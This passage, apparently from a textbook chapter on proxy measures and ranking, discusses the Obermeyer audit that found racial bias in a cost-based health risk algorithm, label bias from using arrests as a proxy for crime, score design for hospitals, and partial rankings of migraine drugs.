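For 300 patients this is about 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a trial would need about 2,995 patients with no cases, assuming each patient's risk is independent of the others'. The same formula applies to the fund with no crash in its 36-month record. If its risk is the same every month, the chance of a crash could still be as high as 8 per cent a month. Lonkar recommends comparing the limit with this upper figure rather than with the observed rate.

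### Auditing a proxy against a second measure

Choosing weights and limits carefully won't help if the scores are wrong. Suppose the safety figures come from patients' own reports, and hospital records show that Q causes five serious side effects per 100 patients instead of three. Q's safety score falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and it no longer dominates T. If benefit and affordability share the remaining weight equally, there is no longer any safety weight at which Q comes first. P now leads until the safety weight reaches 0.29, and R leads after that.

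The service could discover the error only by comparing its proxy with another measure of the same thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a well-known audit of this kind. Large American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year.

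The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score, first on cost and then on health. If a score measures need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average.

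| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have approved the algorithm, even though Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. The paper suggests several reasons, including poverty, lack of transport, mistrust and discrimination. Predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced the problem, because the costs were unequal.

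To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained new algorithms on the same data to predict different outcomes. In the highest-risk group, the share of Black patients was 14.1 per cent when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The predictions were highly correlated, so a designer could easily have thought the choice between them hardly mattered.

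Doctors could have corrected the scores, since the hospital asked them to consider patients above the 55th percentile and gave them further information. The full paper, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in the course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, shows that the doctors corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Letting people override a score is therefore a weak safeguard if the score has already shaped whom they consider.

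### How far the audit goes

A second measure is usually a proxy too. A count of chronic illnesses gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one and includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may understate their illness. The researchers also compared blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measures, and Black patients were again less healthy at the same score. When several measures with different faults agree, they are better evidence than any one of them alone.

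The audit also depends on a judgment about what the algorithm should predict. A health system that wanted only to save money could say that it meant to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes partly aim to reduce spending, but they argue that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies and may increase spending on ordinary care. Predicting avoidable costs or illness would fit that purpose better.

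*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because hospitals measure it reliably and the algorithm predicted it well. That is true if the check is against cost alone, but comparing cost with health separately for each group is also a fairly conventional test, and it revealed the problem.

### What followed the audit

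The researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national set of more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84 per cent.

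The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to stop using it or show there was no problem. The company defended its product. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients. He didn't want hospitals to give up algorithms, because he thought people alone couldn't manage so much health information.

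Later work has reduced the amount of data such audits need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as outcomes to predict. The method could identify the least biased of the three using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, also found that when designers train an algorithm on a proxy, adding information usually improves its predictions of the proxy but can worsen its predictions of the target. Designers often assume that extra information can only improve a prediction.

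Their main example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area, where each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person has probably committed fewer offences, so if neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, she is less likely to offend again. But she is more likely to be arrested again, and an algorithm that predicts arrests using her address will give her a higher risk score. Leaving out the address therefore improves the prediction of crime, even though it makes the algorithm less accurate at predicting arrests.

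Their general rule is to leave out a piece of information if, once the other information is taken into account, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the target, or the reverse. Designers usually can't observe the target, so they need other evidence of how the information relates to it. If the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

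### Publishing several scores

A health service could also publish benefit, affordability and safety separately and leave readers to weigh them. Thomas recommends looking at many metrics together rather than reducing them to one number. Someone judging how fairly a technology company treats its staff would look at promotion and retention as well as hiring, and listen to people who work there. Keeping the metrics separate preserves information that an average loses, but anyone choosing a drug still has to trade one dimension against another, and may not record how they did it.

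Publishing every measure becomes impractical when there are hundreds, as there are for American hospitals. Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024), in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, ask how few scores an agency can publish without encouraging hospitals to neglect something. They set two aims:

- *Improvement*: a hospital that does at least as well as before on every published score should also do at least as well on every underlying measure.
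- *Optimality*: if a hospital can't raise one published score without lowering another, it shouldn't be able to improve one underlying measure without making another worse either.

A single weighted average can achieve optimality if every weight is positive. The option with the highest average can't be dominated, because any option that dominated it would have a higher average, so no such average would pick T. But a single score usually can't achieve improvement. For example, switching from Q to P raises the published score from 0.65 to 0.75, but safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and affordability also falls.

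The number of scores an agency needs depends on how the measures move together. If death rates from pneumonia and COVID-19 always rise and fall in step, publishing either one is enough. If a hospital can reduce pneumonia deaths by prescribing too many antibiotics, the agency has to publish both pneumonia deaths and antibiotic use. In the worst case, hospitals can change every measure independently, and the agency needs one score for each.

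For the current four drugs, benefit and safety would be enough. The only switch that worsens neither is from T to Q, which also improves affordability. Benefit and safety would no longer be enough if a manufacturer could make its drug safer and more effective by charging more. Kabra and colleagues mention a real case of measures changing under pressure. In 2003, the health company PacifiCare began rewarding hospitals for certain medical procedures, and several measures outside the scheme got worse.

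### Leaving some pairs unranked

A ranking can leave some pairs of options unordered. Suppose the officials agree that safety deserves a weight between 0.25 and 0.40, with the rest split equally, but can't narrow it further. Throughout that range, Q comes first and T comes last. P beats R when the weight is below 0.29 and loses to it when the weight is higher. The service can then publish a *partial ranking*, with Q at the top, T at the bottom, and P and R unordered between them.

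Leaving P and R unranked is different from calling them equal. If they were equal, a slight improvement to P would put it ahead. But if P stopped migraines in 91 per cent of patients instead of 90, it would still score higher than R at some weights in the agreed range and lower at others.

Treating unranked drugs as interchangeable would therefore be a mistake. Suppose the service used P, switched to R, and later switched to a new drug that matched P on cost and safety but helped only 88 per cent of patients. Neither switch would violate the partial ranking, since R is unranked against both of the others, yet the service would end up with a drug that P dominates. To prevent this, it has to compare each new drug with the ones it has given up as well as the one it is using.

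A partial ranking also doesn't settle what the service should buy if Q is unavailable. The service could stock both P and R and let patients decide with their doctors. Someone who loses several days a week to migraines may accept a 7 per cent risk of a serious side effect, while someone with an attack every few months probably wouldn't.
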